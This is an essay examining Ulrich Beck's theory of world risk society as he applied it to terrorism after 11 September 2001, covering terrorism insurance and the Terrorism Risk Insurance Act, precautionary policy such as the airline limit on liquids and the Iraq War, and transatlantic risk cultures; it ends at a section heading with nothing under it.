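# Ulrich Beck on terrorism as a world risk after 11 September 2001

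## Beck's theory of risk before 2001 and his writings on terrorism

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist who made his name in 1986 with *Risikogesellschaft*, published in English in 1992 as *Risk Society*. He argued that modern industry had begun to produce dangers that modern institutions could neither calculate nor control, mainly using the examples of nuclear power, chemicals and pollution. Beck held a chair at the University of Munich from 1992, and the university's biography of him, *Personal Data*, also lists posts in London and Paris. After al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001, he extended his theory to terrorism in a series of articles, speeches and books.

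The 1986 book owed much of its fame to its timing. Beck finished the manuscript in April of that year, the month of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine, and added a preface on the accident before publication. Readers hailed him as a forecaster, as Mythen and Walklate (2016) recall in *Not knowing, emancipatory catastrophism and metamorphosis*, and the book eventually appeared in 35 languages. In 2001, Beck's theory had to account for a kind of disaster that he had not considered in the book.

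### Risk and the risk contract

Beck used the word "risk" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean a catastrophe that people anticipate and trace to human decisions. He granted that famine, plague and early death threatened medieval Europeans far more than their descendants. But medieval Europeans attributed such disasters to gods, demons or nature rather than to human decisions, and they could respond with prayer and good works.

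Risk presupposes a decision. Beck traced the modern idea of risk to ocean trade, in which a merchant knew that a ship might sink, weighed the profit against that possibility and could arrange beforehand for others to bear part of the loss. The mathematics of probability, which Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal worked out in letters in 1654, then made risk calculable, so people could hope to control an open future well enough to act in it. Decisions, unlike floods, also raise the question of who is responsible for the harm. Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, linked this question to the decline of religion, because people who no longer see disasters as God's will have to find their own explanations and justifications for them.

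The British anthropologist Mary Douglas held that every society blames someone for its dangers, which would mean that modern risk continues an old practice. Beck replied that premodern people did assign blame, but for threats they believed came from outside society. His reply is only partly convincing, because during the Black Death Christian townspeople blamed human action when they accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them for it. A body of rules for harm that results from lawful, useful work does look modern.

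Beck called these rules the "risk contract" and took much of his account of them from François Ewald, a French philosopher who wrote the history of social insurance. When one worker loses a hand in a machine, it is a misfortune, but if about 10 in every 10,000 workers lose a hand each year, according to the records, the cost can be calculated in advance. At 2,000 marks for each injury, a common fund for 10,000 workers needs 20,000 marks a year, or 2 marks per worker. Nobody has to prove that the factory owner or the worker was at fault. The owner pays a premium, the injured worker receives money, and the state makes the scheme compulsory and adds safety rules. Germany's accident insurance law of 1884 worked roughly this way. Industry could go on causing accidents because society had agreed in advance how to count and pay for them.

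The arithmetic works only if there are many similar past cases from which to take a rate. The damage must also have an upper limit and a price in money, and the victims must live within a definite area and period, so that it is clear whom the fund covers. Beck argued that the largest hazards of late industrial society do not meet these conditions. A severe reactor accident has few precedents, spreads over countries that had no part in the decision to build the reactor, and may harm people not yet born. Risk society, in Beck's sense, begins where the risk contract fails and the public notices. It is a modern society occupied with debating, preventing and managing dangers it has produced itself.

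Beck drew a practical test from this. If engineers call a plant safe but private insurers refuse to cover it in full, the plant lies beyond the limit of calculable risk, and the insurers are the better witnesses because they have money at stake. The test is appealing because it takes the judgement away from both protesters and promoters. However, it sorts hazards by degree rather than cleanly into insurable and uninsurable, since private insurers do cover nuclear plants up to a legal ceiling and governments back part of the rest. Beck knew that the criterion had critics, and he gave a chapter of his later book *World at Risk* to their objections.

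Beck's theory depends on the claim that people must now make decisions about dangers of their own making, without the confidence that they can control them. It does not depend on life having become more dangerous, a point Beck was careful about but his readers often missed. These dangers come mostly from success. CFCs, the chemicals that made refrigerators practical, worked well for about forty-five years before the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed in 1974 that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Beck used the case to show a side effect in his sense, meaning unintended harm produced by industry, science or finance in pursuit of something else. The inventors could not have learned of the harm from accident statistics, because nobody knew that there was anything to count.

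During the 1990s Beck began to write of a "world risk society", extending his idea of the risk society to the global scale, where causes and consequences cross borders and no state can control them alone. CFCs, for example, thin the ozone layer over countries that never made them. LMU Munich (2017) lists a book titled "World Risk Society" for 1999. Not everybody was persuaded that the theory applied outside Germany. At a conference in Britain, a colleague asked Beck whether it had a "German taste", that of a rich and secure country, and said that Britain could not afford to be a risk society. Beck recounted with some relish that the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, broke out in Britain a couple of months later.

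### Who defines a risk, and who answers for it

Expert assessments usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Beck thought that this left out the politics, since somebody must first decide what counts as a harm, and to whom. His term "relations of definition" refers to the rules and powers that determine who decides what counts as a risk, who must prove it and who pays. He modelled the phrase on Karl Marx's "relations of production", the arrangements that determine who owns the factories and who works in them. A company that can require its neighbours to prove that its fumes made them ill has power over them, much as an employer has over workers. Beck argued that the powerful use it to maximise risks for others and minimise them for themselves. This argument is in tension with his better-known claim that the great modern hazards strike rich and poor alike.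 Mythen and Walklate report that he was happy to affirm both, and that this infuriated his opponents.

Such rules can produce what Beck called "organised irresponsibility", a phrase he used in the subtitle of his 1988 book *Gegengifte*. If four factories in one valley emit the same pollutant and the courts require a sick resident to show which one caused the illness, the resident cannot do so, and each additional factory makes the proof harder. Nobody is held responsible for the harm, even though every official, manager and judge may have followed the rules. Mythen and Walklate stress a related sense from Beck's later work, in which institutions continue with countermeasures that cannot reduce the danger because they need to appear in control.

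### The commission on nuclear waste

Beck's main text on terrorism, *The Terrorist Threat* (2002), opens with his account of a scientific commission on nuclear waste. According to Beck, the US Congress had asked the commission to develop a language or set of symbols that could warn people 10,000 years from now about American nuclear waste dumps. Its members were physicists, anthropologists, linguists, neuroscientists, psychologists, molecular biologists, classicists and artists.

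They first studied the oldest surviving messages, looking at how Stonehenge and the pyramids were built and how later ages had read Homer and the Bible. These went back a few thousand years at most, only part of the ten thousand years required, and Homer can still be understood today because generations of scholars kept the language alive. The anthropologists then proposed the skull and crossbones, which needs no language. A historian pointed out that it had stood for resurrection among the alchemists. When a psychologist tried it on three-year-olds, they cried "poison" if it was on a bottle and "pirates" if it was on a wall. Since its meaning changed so easily, there was little hope that it would stay clear for ten thousand years.

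Beck's essay says Congress assigned the task to a commission, which he does not name, but a body with a very similar task came from the executive branch. According to Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025), the Department of Energy set up a Human Interference Task Force in 1980 to find a way to keep future generations from mining or drilling at a full repository without knowing the consequences. The difficulties in the story are real in any case. Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute in Philadelphia, puts the span at around 300 generations and cites the curses on Egyptian tombs as a warning that people understood and ignored. The curses deterred neither looters nor archaeologists, and some took them as a sign of treasure.

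Beck concluded from this that modern people think and act in a world of quantifiable risk, while creating a world of non-quantifiable insecurity as fast as their technology develops. They lack even the words to describe this insecurity. He argued that past decisions about nuclear power, and present ones about genetics, nanotechnology and computing, have consequences that nobody can foresee, control or even communicate to the people who will bear them.

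The story only partly supports that conclusion. It shows a failure to communicate a hazard, not a failure to calculate one. Engineers do estimate how likely a repository is to leak over thousands of years, though their estimates may be disputed. The story is better evidence against the risk contract. People who live 10,000 years from now cannot agree to a premium, sue the operator or collect damages, and if Beck is right about the symbols, they cannot even learn that a hazard exists. In a later version, published in the Taipei Times (2008), Beck used the story for the more obvious purpose of arguing against nuclear power.

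The waste commission is an odd opening for an essay on terrorism, since nobody buried the waste to hurt anyone. Beck used it because he believed the attacks of 2001 had left politicians with a similar problem, in that their words no longer fitted what they had to describe.

### The writings on terrorism in order

Beck wrote quickly. The first of these texts appeared less than eight weeks after the attacks, while American forces were fighting in Afghanistan.

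- 5 November 2001: In the *New Statesman*, a British weekly, Beck (2001), in *The fight for a cosmopolitan future*, took up the old joke that only an attack from Mars could unite the world and called 11 September an attack from "our inner Mars". The article introduces the claim that the fear of terrorism brings back the strong state and at the same time forces states to cooperate, either as surveillance states or as cosmopolitan ones.
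- 6 November 2001: "Globalisation's Chernobyl", in the *Financial Times*, turned the argument on economics. In the summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the attacks had exposed the shortcomings of neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should take over much of the work of states, as an answer to the world's conflicts.
- November 2001: A speech to the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, added the argument about language. A German edition followed in 2002 and an English version a year later, when Beck (2003), in *The Silence of Words*, argued that pairs of concepts such as "war" and "peace", "friend" and "foe" or "war" and "crime" no longer grasp what is happening.
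- 5 December 2001: Beck, in *The cosmopolitan state*, reworked the *New Statesman* article for the online magazine *Eurozine* and added a distinction between the attack itself and the threat that remains in people's minds after it.
- 2002: *The Terrorist Threat*, in the journal *Theory, Culture and Society*, brought terrorism into the general theory beside ecological and financial crises, and named what sets it apart, which is intention in place of accident.
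- 2005: "War Is Peace", in *Security Dialogue*, moved on to what Beck called post-national war, in which states fight for human rights or against terrorists and no longer chiefly for territory. LMU Munich's *Ulrich Beck*, a register of his journal articles, has a German piece on post-national war from as early as 1999, so this strand of his thinking is older than the attacks.
- 15 February 2006: In a public lecture at the London School of Economics Beck gave the shortest statement of the whole theory, and used the Iraq War, which the United States and its allies had begun in 2003, as his example of a decision that governments took without the knowledge that it required.
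- 2007: *Weltrisikogesellschaft*, in English *World at Risk* (2009), gathered these arguments into a book and added a fuller account of how governments, terrorists and the media stage the threat before the public.

Beck's political commentary on the attacks came before his theoretical treatment of them. In the autumn of 2001 he hoped that the attacks might end American unilateralism, and he saw in the new alliance a chance to build a different kind of Europe. In December, however, he allowed that the common interest might collapse under the strain of the military operations. His 2006 lecture was less hopeful and dwelt on governments that curtail civil liberties without averting the danger. Events had not borne out his earlier hopes, but he kept his theory, and in *World at Risk* he returned to *Risk Society*, the book in which he had first set it out. He found that much of it now read like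 a description of the world after the attacks. He was also touched by it because, despite the book's dramatic tone, the world of 1986 seemed to him idyllic and still "terror free".

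## How terrorism differs from accidents and what the two share

Beck distinguished three kinds of global danger: ecological dangers such as climate change, financial crises, and terrorism. The first two are side effects, while terrorist attacks are what he called intentional catastrophes, which people cause by exploiting the vulnerability of modern society. Because he put all three under one theory, he had to show both that terrorism is enough like a reactor accident to belong there and that the attackers' intention makes a difference.

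### What the three dangers have in common

All three come from human decisions, unlike earthquakes. In terrorism, these include the decision to attack and the earlier decisions by which modern society built the things that attackers turn against it. The hijackers of 2001 brought little more than knives. Airlines supplied the aircraft and the fuel, and developers had put tens of thousands of office workers into two towers.

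In his 2006 lecture Beck added three further features, one of which was delocalisation. It means that causes and consequences do not stay in one place, and he applied it to time and society as well as space. Greenhouse gases cross borders, nuclear waste remains dangerous long after the decision to produce it, and a financial crisis involves so many transactions that nobody can reliably say who caused which loss.

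Terrorism fits the part about space well. Some of the hijackers had lived in Hamburg and trained in Afghanistan. European reinsurers, which insure other insurers, carried the heaviest financial burden, according to *Terrorism Insurance 2005*, an article by Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan (2005) in a magazine of the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Terrorism fits the other parts less well. An attack is over in a morning, without the decades of delay that make nuclear waste so hard to judge, and its organisers often boast of it. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001 are an exception, because the public still did not know four years later who had sent them.

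Beck's idea of incalculability covered more than a shortage of data. It included "non-knowing", his word for ignorance that more research may not remove. He drew on the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who separated chances that people can calculate from those they cannot. Keynes wrote in 1937 of the price of copper twenty years ahead, "We simply do not know." Beck added that people disagree about which harms matter most, and calculating probabilities would not settle that disagreement. He observed that many Europeans worried more about climate change than about terrorism, while Americans tended to rank them the other way, and each side thought the other hysterical.

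Beck followed Ewald in arguing that the risk contract fails when harm is irreversible and therefore beyond compensation. His examples were a permanently changed climate, irreversible interventions in human genetics, and terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. The attacks of 11 September did not involve such weapons, and insurers paid the insured losses. Money could not restore the dead, but the risk contract had always covered deaths in factory accidents, which were just as irreversible. It is therefore doubtful that a conventional attack meets this condition, though a nuclear one easily would.

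### Six substitutions

In *The Terrorist Threat* Beck listed six things that change when the danger is terrorism.

| Ecological and financial dangers | Terrorism |
|---|---|
| Accident | Intention |
| Active trust | Active mistrust |
| Individual risk | Systemic risk |
| Private insurance | State insurance (in part) |
| Experts define the danger | States and intelligence agencies define it |
| Many competing expert views | Simplified enemy images |

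The first four rows are claims about the danger and how people live with it. The last two concern the politics of security, in which governments take over from quarrelling experts.

Intention matters because safety calculations often rely on coincidences being rare. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If nothing connects the two failures, both pumps will fail on the same day about once in a million days. A saboteur who knows the plant will disable both, so that figure no longer applies. Engineers do allow for some common causes, such as a flood that disables both pumps, but a saboteur, unlike a flood, can look for the weakest point in the design.

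The British sociologist Anthony Giddens uses "active trust" to mean trust that people and institutions must keep earning because custom no longer guarantees it. An airline earns it by publishing its safety record and inviting inspection. Beck thought that terrorism reverses this, so that travellers have to show at the security gate that they are harmless. The same suspicion can spread to neighbours, foreigners and whole governments, with no obvious place to stop, because anyone might be a threat. This seems right about airports but too sweeping as an account of public feeling. American polls recorded a sharp rise in trust in the federal government in the autumn of 2001, so at first many people trusted the state more even as they grew more suspicious of strangers.

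When risk moves from individual to systemic, the people exposed to it have less control over it. A factory owner who fears fire can install sprinklers, and the insurer will lower the premium. The firms in the World Trade Center had no such option. Their safety depended partly on the security checks at Boston's Logan airport, and nothing they did in their own offices could have stopped the aircraft. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan call this interdependence. It also causes losses after an attack. When the federal government grounded all civilian flights, the city of Chicago lost business and claimed on its insurance. In March 2004 it learned that it would get nothing, because its policy covered only the direct result of an insured peril.

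Here Beck's table makes terrorism look more exceptional than it is. Financial crises and climate change are also systemic risks, and neither leaves the individual much to decide. The left-hand entry describes a factory accident better than the global dangers Beck set beside terrorism. The table also exaggerates how much terrorism differs in insurance, since governments were backing part of the cover for nuclear plants long before 2001. Only intention, and the mistrust that follows from it, clearly separates terrorism from Beck's other two kinds of danger.

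### Hazards that someone can release

The three kinds of danger also reinforce one another. An attacker can deliberately release any hazard that technology stores up in normal operation. A tank of chlorine is an industrial risk with an accident rate, but Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan warn that bombing one in Washington could kill and injure hundreds of thousands of people. They make a similar point about networks, in which any aircraft, letter or shipping container can become a weapon against the whole system. In this respect, terrorism gives the hazards on Beck's original list another cause rather than adding new ones, and it makes each safety debate about reactors or chemical works a debate about security too.

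A run of natural disasters and a falling stock market had already weakened reinsurers when the claims from 11 September arrived. Most of them then drastically cut their terrorism cover or stopped offering it.

In 2006 Beck wrote that genetic modification, communications technology and artificial intelligence together undermine the state's monopoly of force and make possible an "individualization of war". By this he meant that small groups, or even single people, could do violence on a scale that once required an army. He thought effective global measures could still prevent this.

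The attacks of 2001 are weak evidence for this. Nineteen men carried them out with an organisation's money and training, and passenger jets were not a new technology. The anthrax letters are stronger evidence. American investigators eventually attributed them to one man who worked in an army laboratory, though some scientists doubted the proof. If the investigators were right, however, the state had supplied both his skill and the germs.

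### Whether private insurers can cover terrorism

Beck wrote that state insurance partly replaces private insurance for terrorism, and that businesses, insurers and states would have to "negotiate and distribute the costs". This matters because he had used private insurers' refusal to cover a risk as his practical test of whether it is calculable, and the American market after 2001 is the best trial of that test so far.

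Before the attacks, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without naming it or charging for it. They continued to do so after the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan put the claims from the 11 September attacks at $32.5 billion, nearly twice those from Hurricane Andrew, the previous record. By early 2002, 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from every kind of commercial policy except workers' compensation.

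Chicago's O'Hare airport shows how far prices moved. Before the attacks it had $750 million of terrorism cover for $125,000 a year. Afterwards insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. Dividing the premium by the cover gives the rate:

- Before: $125,000 / $750 million = 0.017 per cent, a fair price if a total loss happens about once in 6,000 years.
- After: $6.9 million / $150 million = 4.6 per cent, a fair price if a total loss happens about once in 22 years.

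The insurance rate for O'Hare had risen about 276-fold. Insurers did not necessarily expect terrorists to destroy the airport every 22 years, since a premium also covers partial losses, expenses, profit and the insurer's own uncertainty. But no body of evidence justified the earlier rate either. Insurers had based it on a past in which losses were small. This is what Beck meant when he said that past experience encourages people to anticipate the wrong kind of risk.

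Other evidence counts against Beck. In *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society*, Philip Bougen (2009), a scholar of accounting and insurance, tests Beck's thesis against the debates in Congress. He cites the aviation director of New Orleans airport, who told a hearing in October 2001 that after 20 September the airport could get only a policy that excluded terrorism. A short while later one insurer offered $50 million of cover for $450,000, and another offered the same amount for just over $300,000. By the fourth week of October the airport had an offer of a further $100 million for $573,000. The rate had fallen from 0.9 per cent to under 0.6 per cent in about a month, before the government had spent any money on the problem.

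Insurers soon learned to price by place as well. In 2004 a consumer advocate showed the Senate what it would cost per year to insure a $10 million building with $5 million of contents against terrorism: $300 in most of the country, $6,200 in five cities of moderate risk, such as Boston and Houston, and $50,000 in New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco. Without federal support, he estimated, the highest premium would rise to $71,500. That increase is steep, but it would hardly end the market.

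Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, similarly found that the insurance system compensated the losses of 11 September reasonably well, and that insurers and government then rearranged markets so that cover continued in many places. They concluded that this challenges many of Beck's claims about insurability. But they also found that insurers' own judgements about uncertainty could cause shortages of cover and exclude some customers, adding to the insecurity the industry was supposed to relieve. Reinsurers and capital markets had also begun to design new ways to finance catastrophes, which Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, attributed both to worries about uninsurability and to "capitalist ingenuity".

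Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, who may decline it, and promises federal help with very large losses. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the current terms. Help begins only after the Treasury Secretary has certified an attack as terrorism and the industry's losses for the year have passed $200 million. Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in premiums on the relevant policies last year and now owes $700 million in claims. It pays the first $200 million, which is 20 per cent of its premiums, and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury pays the other $400 million.

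Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but if total insured losses stay below a threshold, $58.7 billion in 2026, the Treasury must later recover 140 per cent of what it paid. It adds a surcharge to commercial policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. For attacks up to that size, the arrangement resembles a compulsory loan more than state insurance. Once insured losses pass $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor any insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more. The law thus gives a figure for what Beck, who never gave one, described as damage beyond compensation.

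A large market for terrorism insurance has grown up under the Act. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, slightly more than the insured losses of 11 September at 2024 prices. The estimate excludes captive insurers, which firms set up to insure themselves. In early 2003 only 20 to 30 per cent of businesses bought the cover. The share is now between about 60 and nearly 80 per cent, depending on the measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), though the Treasury has recently seen some decline. The Treasury has never certified an attack or made a payment under the Act, so nobody knows how well the scheme would work.

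Congress meant the Act to last three years but has extended it four times, most recently in December 2019, and the programme now expires on 31 December 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to continue it through 2034, according to *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034* (Hemenway, 2026). The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on 28 September. The two bills differed, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026), so the chambers still had to agree on one text.

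Beck's claim that the state "partly" replaces private insurers is defensible, since the state has backed them for more than two decades. The Congressional Research Service sees little success in developing a lasting private solution and considers it uncertain whether cover would stay available and affordable without the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. But "partly" makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any mixture of public and private money would fit. The state's role has also shrunk, whereas one would expect it to grow if terrorism were pushing private insurers out. In 2005 the government would have paid 90 per cent of an insurer's losses above its deductible, against 80 per cent today, and successive renewals have raised the sum that the industry must lose before it receives any help.

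Bougen argues that lobbying secured state support for terrorism insurance in 2002, and that later renewals owed more to politics and the war on terror than to any proof that private cover was impossible. In October 2001, an insurance representative told Congress in writing that terrorism was "not quantifiable and therefore not insurable", but said at the hearing that it was not quantifiable "at this stage". Beck considered insurers good witnesses because they had money at stake, but this also gives them a reason to call a risk uninsurable when Congress is considering free reinsurance.

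### Attackers who adapt

Insurers can price terrorism cover without having calculated the risk. An industry representative admitted to Congress in 2005 that much of the work on terrorism "really is guesswork". Intention probably makes guessing harder, because terrorists watch what defenders do and change their targets and methods accordingly. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan call this dynamic uncertainty.

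Unlike a fire, an attacker can respond to a precaution by choosing another target. Suppose two neighbouring office buildings each face a 2 per cent yearly chance of a fire and the same chance of an attack. If one owner installs sprinklers, the chance of fire there may fall to 1 per cent while the neighbour's stays the same. If the owner puts up barriers against truck bombs, the attackers may go next door, where the chance of an attack rises to 3 per cent. A company that insures both buildings gains nothing from the barriers. Its records of past attacks also become less useful, because the defences have since changed. Governments keep much of what they know about terrorist groups secret, whereas a century of hurricane records is public.

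Yet insurers have always covered some deliberate harm. Burglars choose their houses and adapt to new locks, but theft insurance is an ordinary business because there are many burglars, each takes a limited amount, and their choices average out to a fairly steady rate. Intention can even help with prediction, because people who want to shock a nation prefer famous buildings in large cities. This is why the same building costs much more to insure against terrorism in New York than in most of the country. An insurer may have a reasonable idea of where an attack is likely but very little idea of when.

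Insurers struggle to cover harm that is rare, enormous and able to strike many customers at once. Terrorists' intent makes such harm harder to estimate, but accidents can cause it too. In 2006 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of senior American officials, examined why so little private insurance existed for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Bougen reports that the group attributed the shortage mainly to the nature, scale and uncertainty of such damage "however caused", and much less to terrorism as such.

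## How the expectation of attack drives precaution

Beck thought that the expectation of further attacks mattered more in politics than the attack that had already happened, and he tried to explain how it leads governments to act without evidence. An insurer may refuse to cover a risk it cannot estimate, but a government cannot refuse to protect its citizens, even from an attack whose time, place and method nobody knows.

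### From one attack to the next

In Beck's sense, the risk of a bombing is the expectation that it will happen, while the bombing itself is a catastrophe. Once the bomb has gone off, the risk has "already moved elsewhere", as Beck put it in his 2006 lecture, to the next attack, to a war or to the loss of civil liberties. People can keep expecting another catastrophe after the first has ended, because a year without an attack does not prove that the next will also pass without one.

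People learn of the threat of an attack from news pictures, official warnings and queues at security gates. Beck called this "staging", though he did not mean that anybody fakes the danger. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), he argued that Western media, politicians and armed forces help to manufacture the worldwide expectation of attack without wanting to. From 2002 to 2011 the American government announced the level of danger in five colours, and the national level never fell to either of the lowest two.

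Frightened citizens then demand protection. Politicians provide it because, in Beck's view, failing to act harms them much more than overreacting. A minister who closes a station over a false alarm annoys commuters for a day, whereas one who ignores a warning before a bombing may lose office. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe a similar "action bias", which is more likely when people can get credit for responding to a risk. Intelligence analysts have the same incentive. The retired Israeli general Shlomo Brom observed that after the surprise of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli analysts protected themselves with bleak forecasts, because they became heroes if they were right and everybody was too relieved to care if they were wrong.

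The protective measures then confirm the threat. Soldiers at a railway station may reassure travellers, but they also remind them that an attack is possible. When officials promise safety, the next attack looks like a broken promise, and public demand for protection rises again.

Beck offered little evidence for this last step, and Mythen and Walklate concede that researchers know much more about how institutions handle uncertainty than about how individuals do. Staging also cannot fully explain how people judge the risk. Americans everywhere saw the same pictures in 2001, but when Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) surveyed 973 Americans that November for *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, people living within 100 miles of the towers estimated terrorist risks differently from people living farther away. The two groups' estimates of routine risks, such as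 other violent crime, did not differ.

### Paralysis and the surrender of freedom

In December 2001 Beck described two traps that the terrorists had set. The first was paralysis, because people who see the whole world as a terror risk become incapable of action. Capitalism requires optimism, so their fear could also push an already stumbling economy into crisis. The second was the surrender of freedom, because politicians could exploit the fear, and the demand for security would then destroy freedom and democracy, which Beck considered the real superiority of modern society. Once people have to choose between freedom and survival, he wrote, "it is already too late", because most of them will choose survival. As an antidote he recommended a dose of cynicism, and recalled how many ends of the world Europeans had already survived, from Chernobyl to mad cow disease.

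The attacks did not paralyse governments or the American economy. Governments went to war and rewrote their laws within weeks, and American economists later dated the end of the 2001 recession to November, the month before Beck's article appeared.

His fear for freedom has more support. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) describes research in which people who felt more threatened after the attacks were more willing to restrict civil liberties. In a 2001 poll, almost half of the Americans questioned strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if it intruded on some people. That is fewer than the "most people" Beck predicted.

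### The limit on liquids

Beck opened *World at Risk* with a foiled attack. In August 2006 British police arrested a group of men who planned to use liquid explosives in soft-drink bottles to blow up several airliners flying from Heathrow to North America. On 6 November the European Union limited liquids in hand luggage to containers of 100 millilitres. Beck was struck by how readily millions of passengers who had never been in danger from the plot gave up a small freedom because of it.

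The case shows how much an anticipated catastrophe can change. It is a weaker example of acting in ignorance, because the police had watched the men for weeks, officials knew the method they were guarding against, and in 2009 a jury convicted three of the men of conspiring to bomb aircraft. The rule was precautionary because it applied to every passenger on every flight, for as long as somebody might try the method again.

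The 100-millilitre limit on liquids began to loosen only when airports bought scanners that can examine liquids inside a bag. In September 2024, the European Commission reimposed the limit even at airports with these scanners, because of doubts about how well they worked. It approved an improved model in July 2025, and Heathrow dropped the limit in January 2026. American airports stopped making passengers take off their shoes in July 2025 but kept their limit on liquids. Governments imposed the liquids rule within three months but took almost twenty years to start lifting it. They started lifting it because they had better scanners, and no official had to declare that the danger was over.

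### Acting on what nobody knows

Beck's idea of non-knowing covers several kinds of ignorance, which Mythen and Walklate list as provisional non-knowing, unacknowledged non-knowing, and a conscious or unconscious inability to know. Detectives who have not yet traced a bomb's maker are provisionally ignorant. An agency that presents a guess as a fact has not acknowledged its ignorance. It may also be conscious that it cannot tell which of a thousand sympathisers will turn violent, but unconscious of its inability to foresee a method of attack that nobody there has imagined.

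Beck again drew on Ewald to discuss decisions made under such ignorance. Ewald argued that precaution replaces compensation when the science is uncertain and the damage may be serious and irreversible. The idea comes from environmental law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such damage. Ewald compared precaution to the method of the philosopher René Descartes, who imagined a malicious demon that deceived him about everything. Decision-makers must likewise consider what they do not know, dread and suspect, and must imagine the worst. But Descartes used the demon to find something he could not doubt, while a government has to act when still in doubt. Beck concluded that imagination, suspicion and fear now join knowledge in such decisions, and that the line between reason and hysteria blurs.

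His main example was the Iraq War. The United States and its allies fought it at least partly to keep chemical or nuclear weapons from reaching terrorists, although they could not know whether this would happen. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) makes the same case in much more detail. The American National Security Strategy of September 2002 promised action against threats "before they are fully formed". President George W. Bush warned that a country that waits for threats to materialise will have waited too long. In the same year, the European Union's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, defended environmental precaution by saying that nobody who smells smoke waits for the house to burn down.

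The two governments also reversed the burden of proof. During the 1990s, the United States and the UN Security Council had to find evidence of Iraqi weapons to justify further measures. By early 2003, Washington and London were insisting that Saddam Hussein prove he had none. Stern and Wiener point out that this would have been hard, because disclosing some weapons would have aroused suspicion that he was hiding more, and denying he had any made him appear to be stonewalling. UN inspectors returned and found nothing, but this did not persuade American intelligence agencies.

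Stern and Wiener distinguish two errors: overlooking a real danger (a false negative) and acting on an imaginary one (a false positive). Policies that reduce one error tend to increase the other. The attacks of 11 September were a false negative. The invasion of Iraq was a false positive, since searchers found no weapons of mass destruction there afterwards, and Stern and Wiener think the memory of the earlier failure helped to cause it.

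The French economist Olivier Godard objected that the war did not follow the European Commission's version of the precautionary principle, which requires scientific assessment and proportionate, provisional measures. Stern and Wiener agree but reply that the war matched the more aggressive versions, which omit such analysis.

Iraq is also a doubtful example of ignorance that research could not remove. Inspectors were in the country and could have kept looking. The CIA director told Bush that the case for finding weapons was a "slam dunk", and officials in London removed caveats from the dossier they published. Beck's phrase "more or less unadmitted not-knowing" fits this conduct well, but it describes people who concealed how little they knew. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, presented the decision as a choice under uncertainty only after the war.

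Beck conceded that doing nothing rests on non-knowing as much as going to war does, because terrorists might obtain such weapons while governments hesitate for lack of proof. He did not claim that non-knowing counted against the war, and a government therefore cannot use his framework to decide whether to invade. He condemned the war for its results, saying that it had spread the terrorist violence it was supposed to prevent and had made Iraq a recruiting ground.

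Stern and Wiener propose that a White House office weigh all the risks a counterterrorism measure would reduce or create before the government adopts it, as officials already do for environmental rules. Such a review would not have settled whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but some of the harms of an invasion were much easier to foresee.

### European and American risk cultures

Beck thought that when science cannot settle how large a danger is, people judge it by their cultural beliefs. He adapted the American political scientist Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" into a "clash of risk cultures" between people who believe in a given danger and people who don't. He expected conflicts like the one between Europeans and Americans over climate change and terrorism to dominate the new era, as class conflict had dominated the industrial one. He also thought these beliefs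 could change suddenly. Before September 2001, he wrote, Europeans and Americans had disagreed about climate change but not about terrorism. If the military view of terrorism prevailed, Europe would look like an outsider preoccupied with luxury problems.

Stern and Wiener see the division over precaution as mainly between right and left, with each side favouring precaution against the dangers it takes seriously and demanding proof of the others. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, asked the United Nations in 2002 whether there were new and definite findings that justified a war, while the Bush administration rejected the Kyoto climate treaty because the science was incomplete. Views also differed within Europe and the United States. Blair led a European government into Iraq, and the former vice-president Al Gore wanted bold action on the climate before every detail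 was known. Stern and Wiener also cite the terrorism scholar Peter Chalk, who found that West Europeans had accepted special antiterrorist laws only in countries that had suffered long campaigns of terror. Experience of attack can therefore explain a change of view after 3,000 deaths, with little need for a theory of risk religions.

### Precaution as a technique of government

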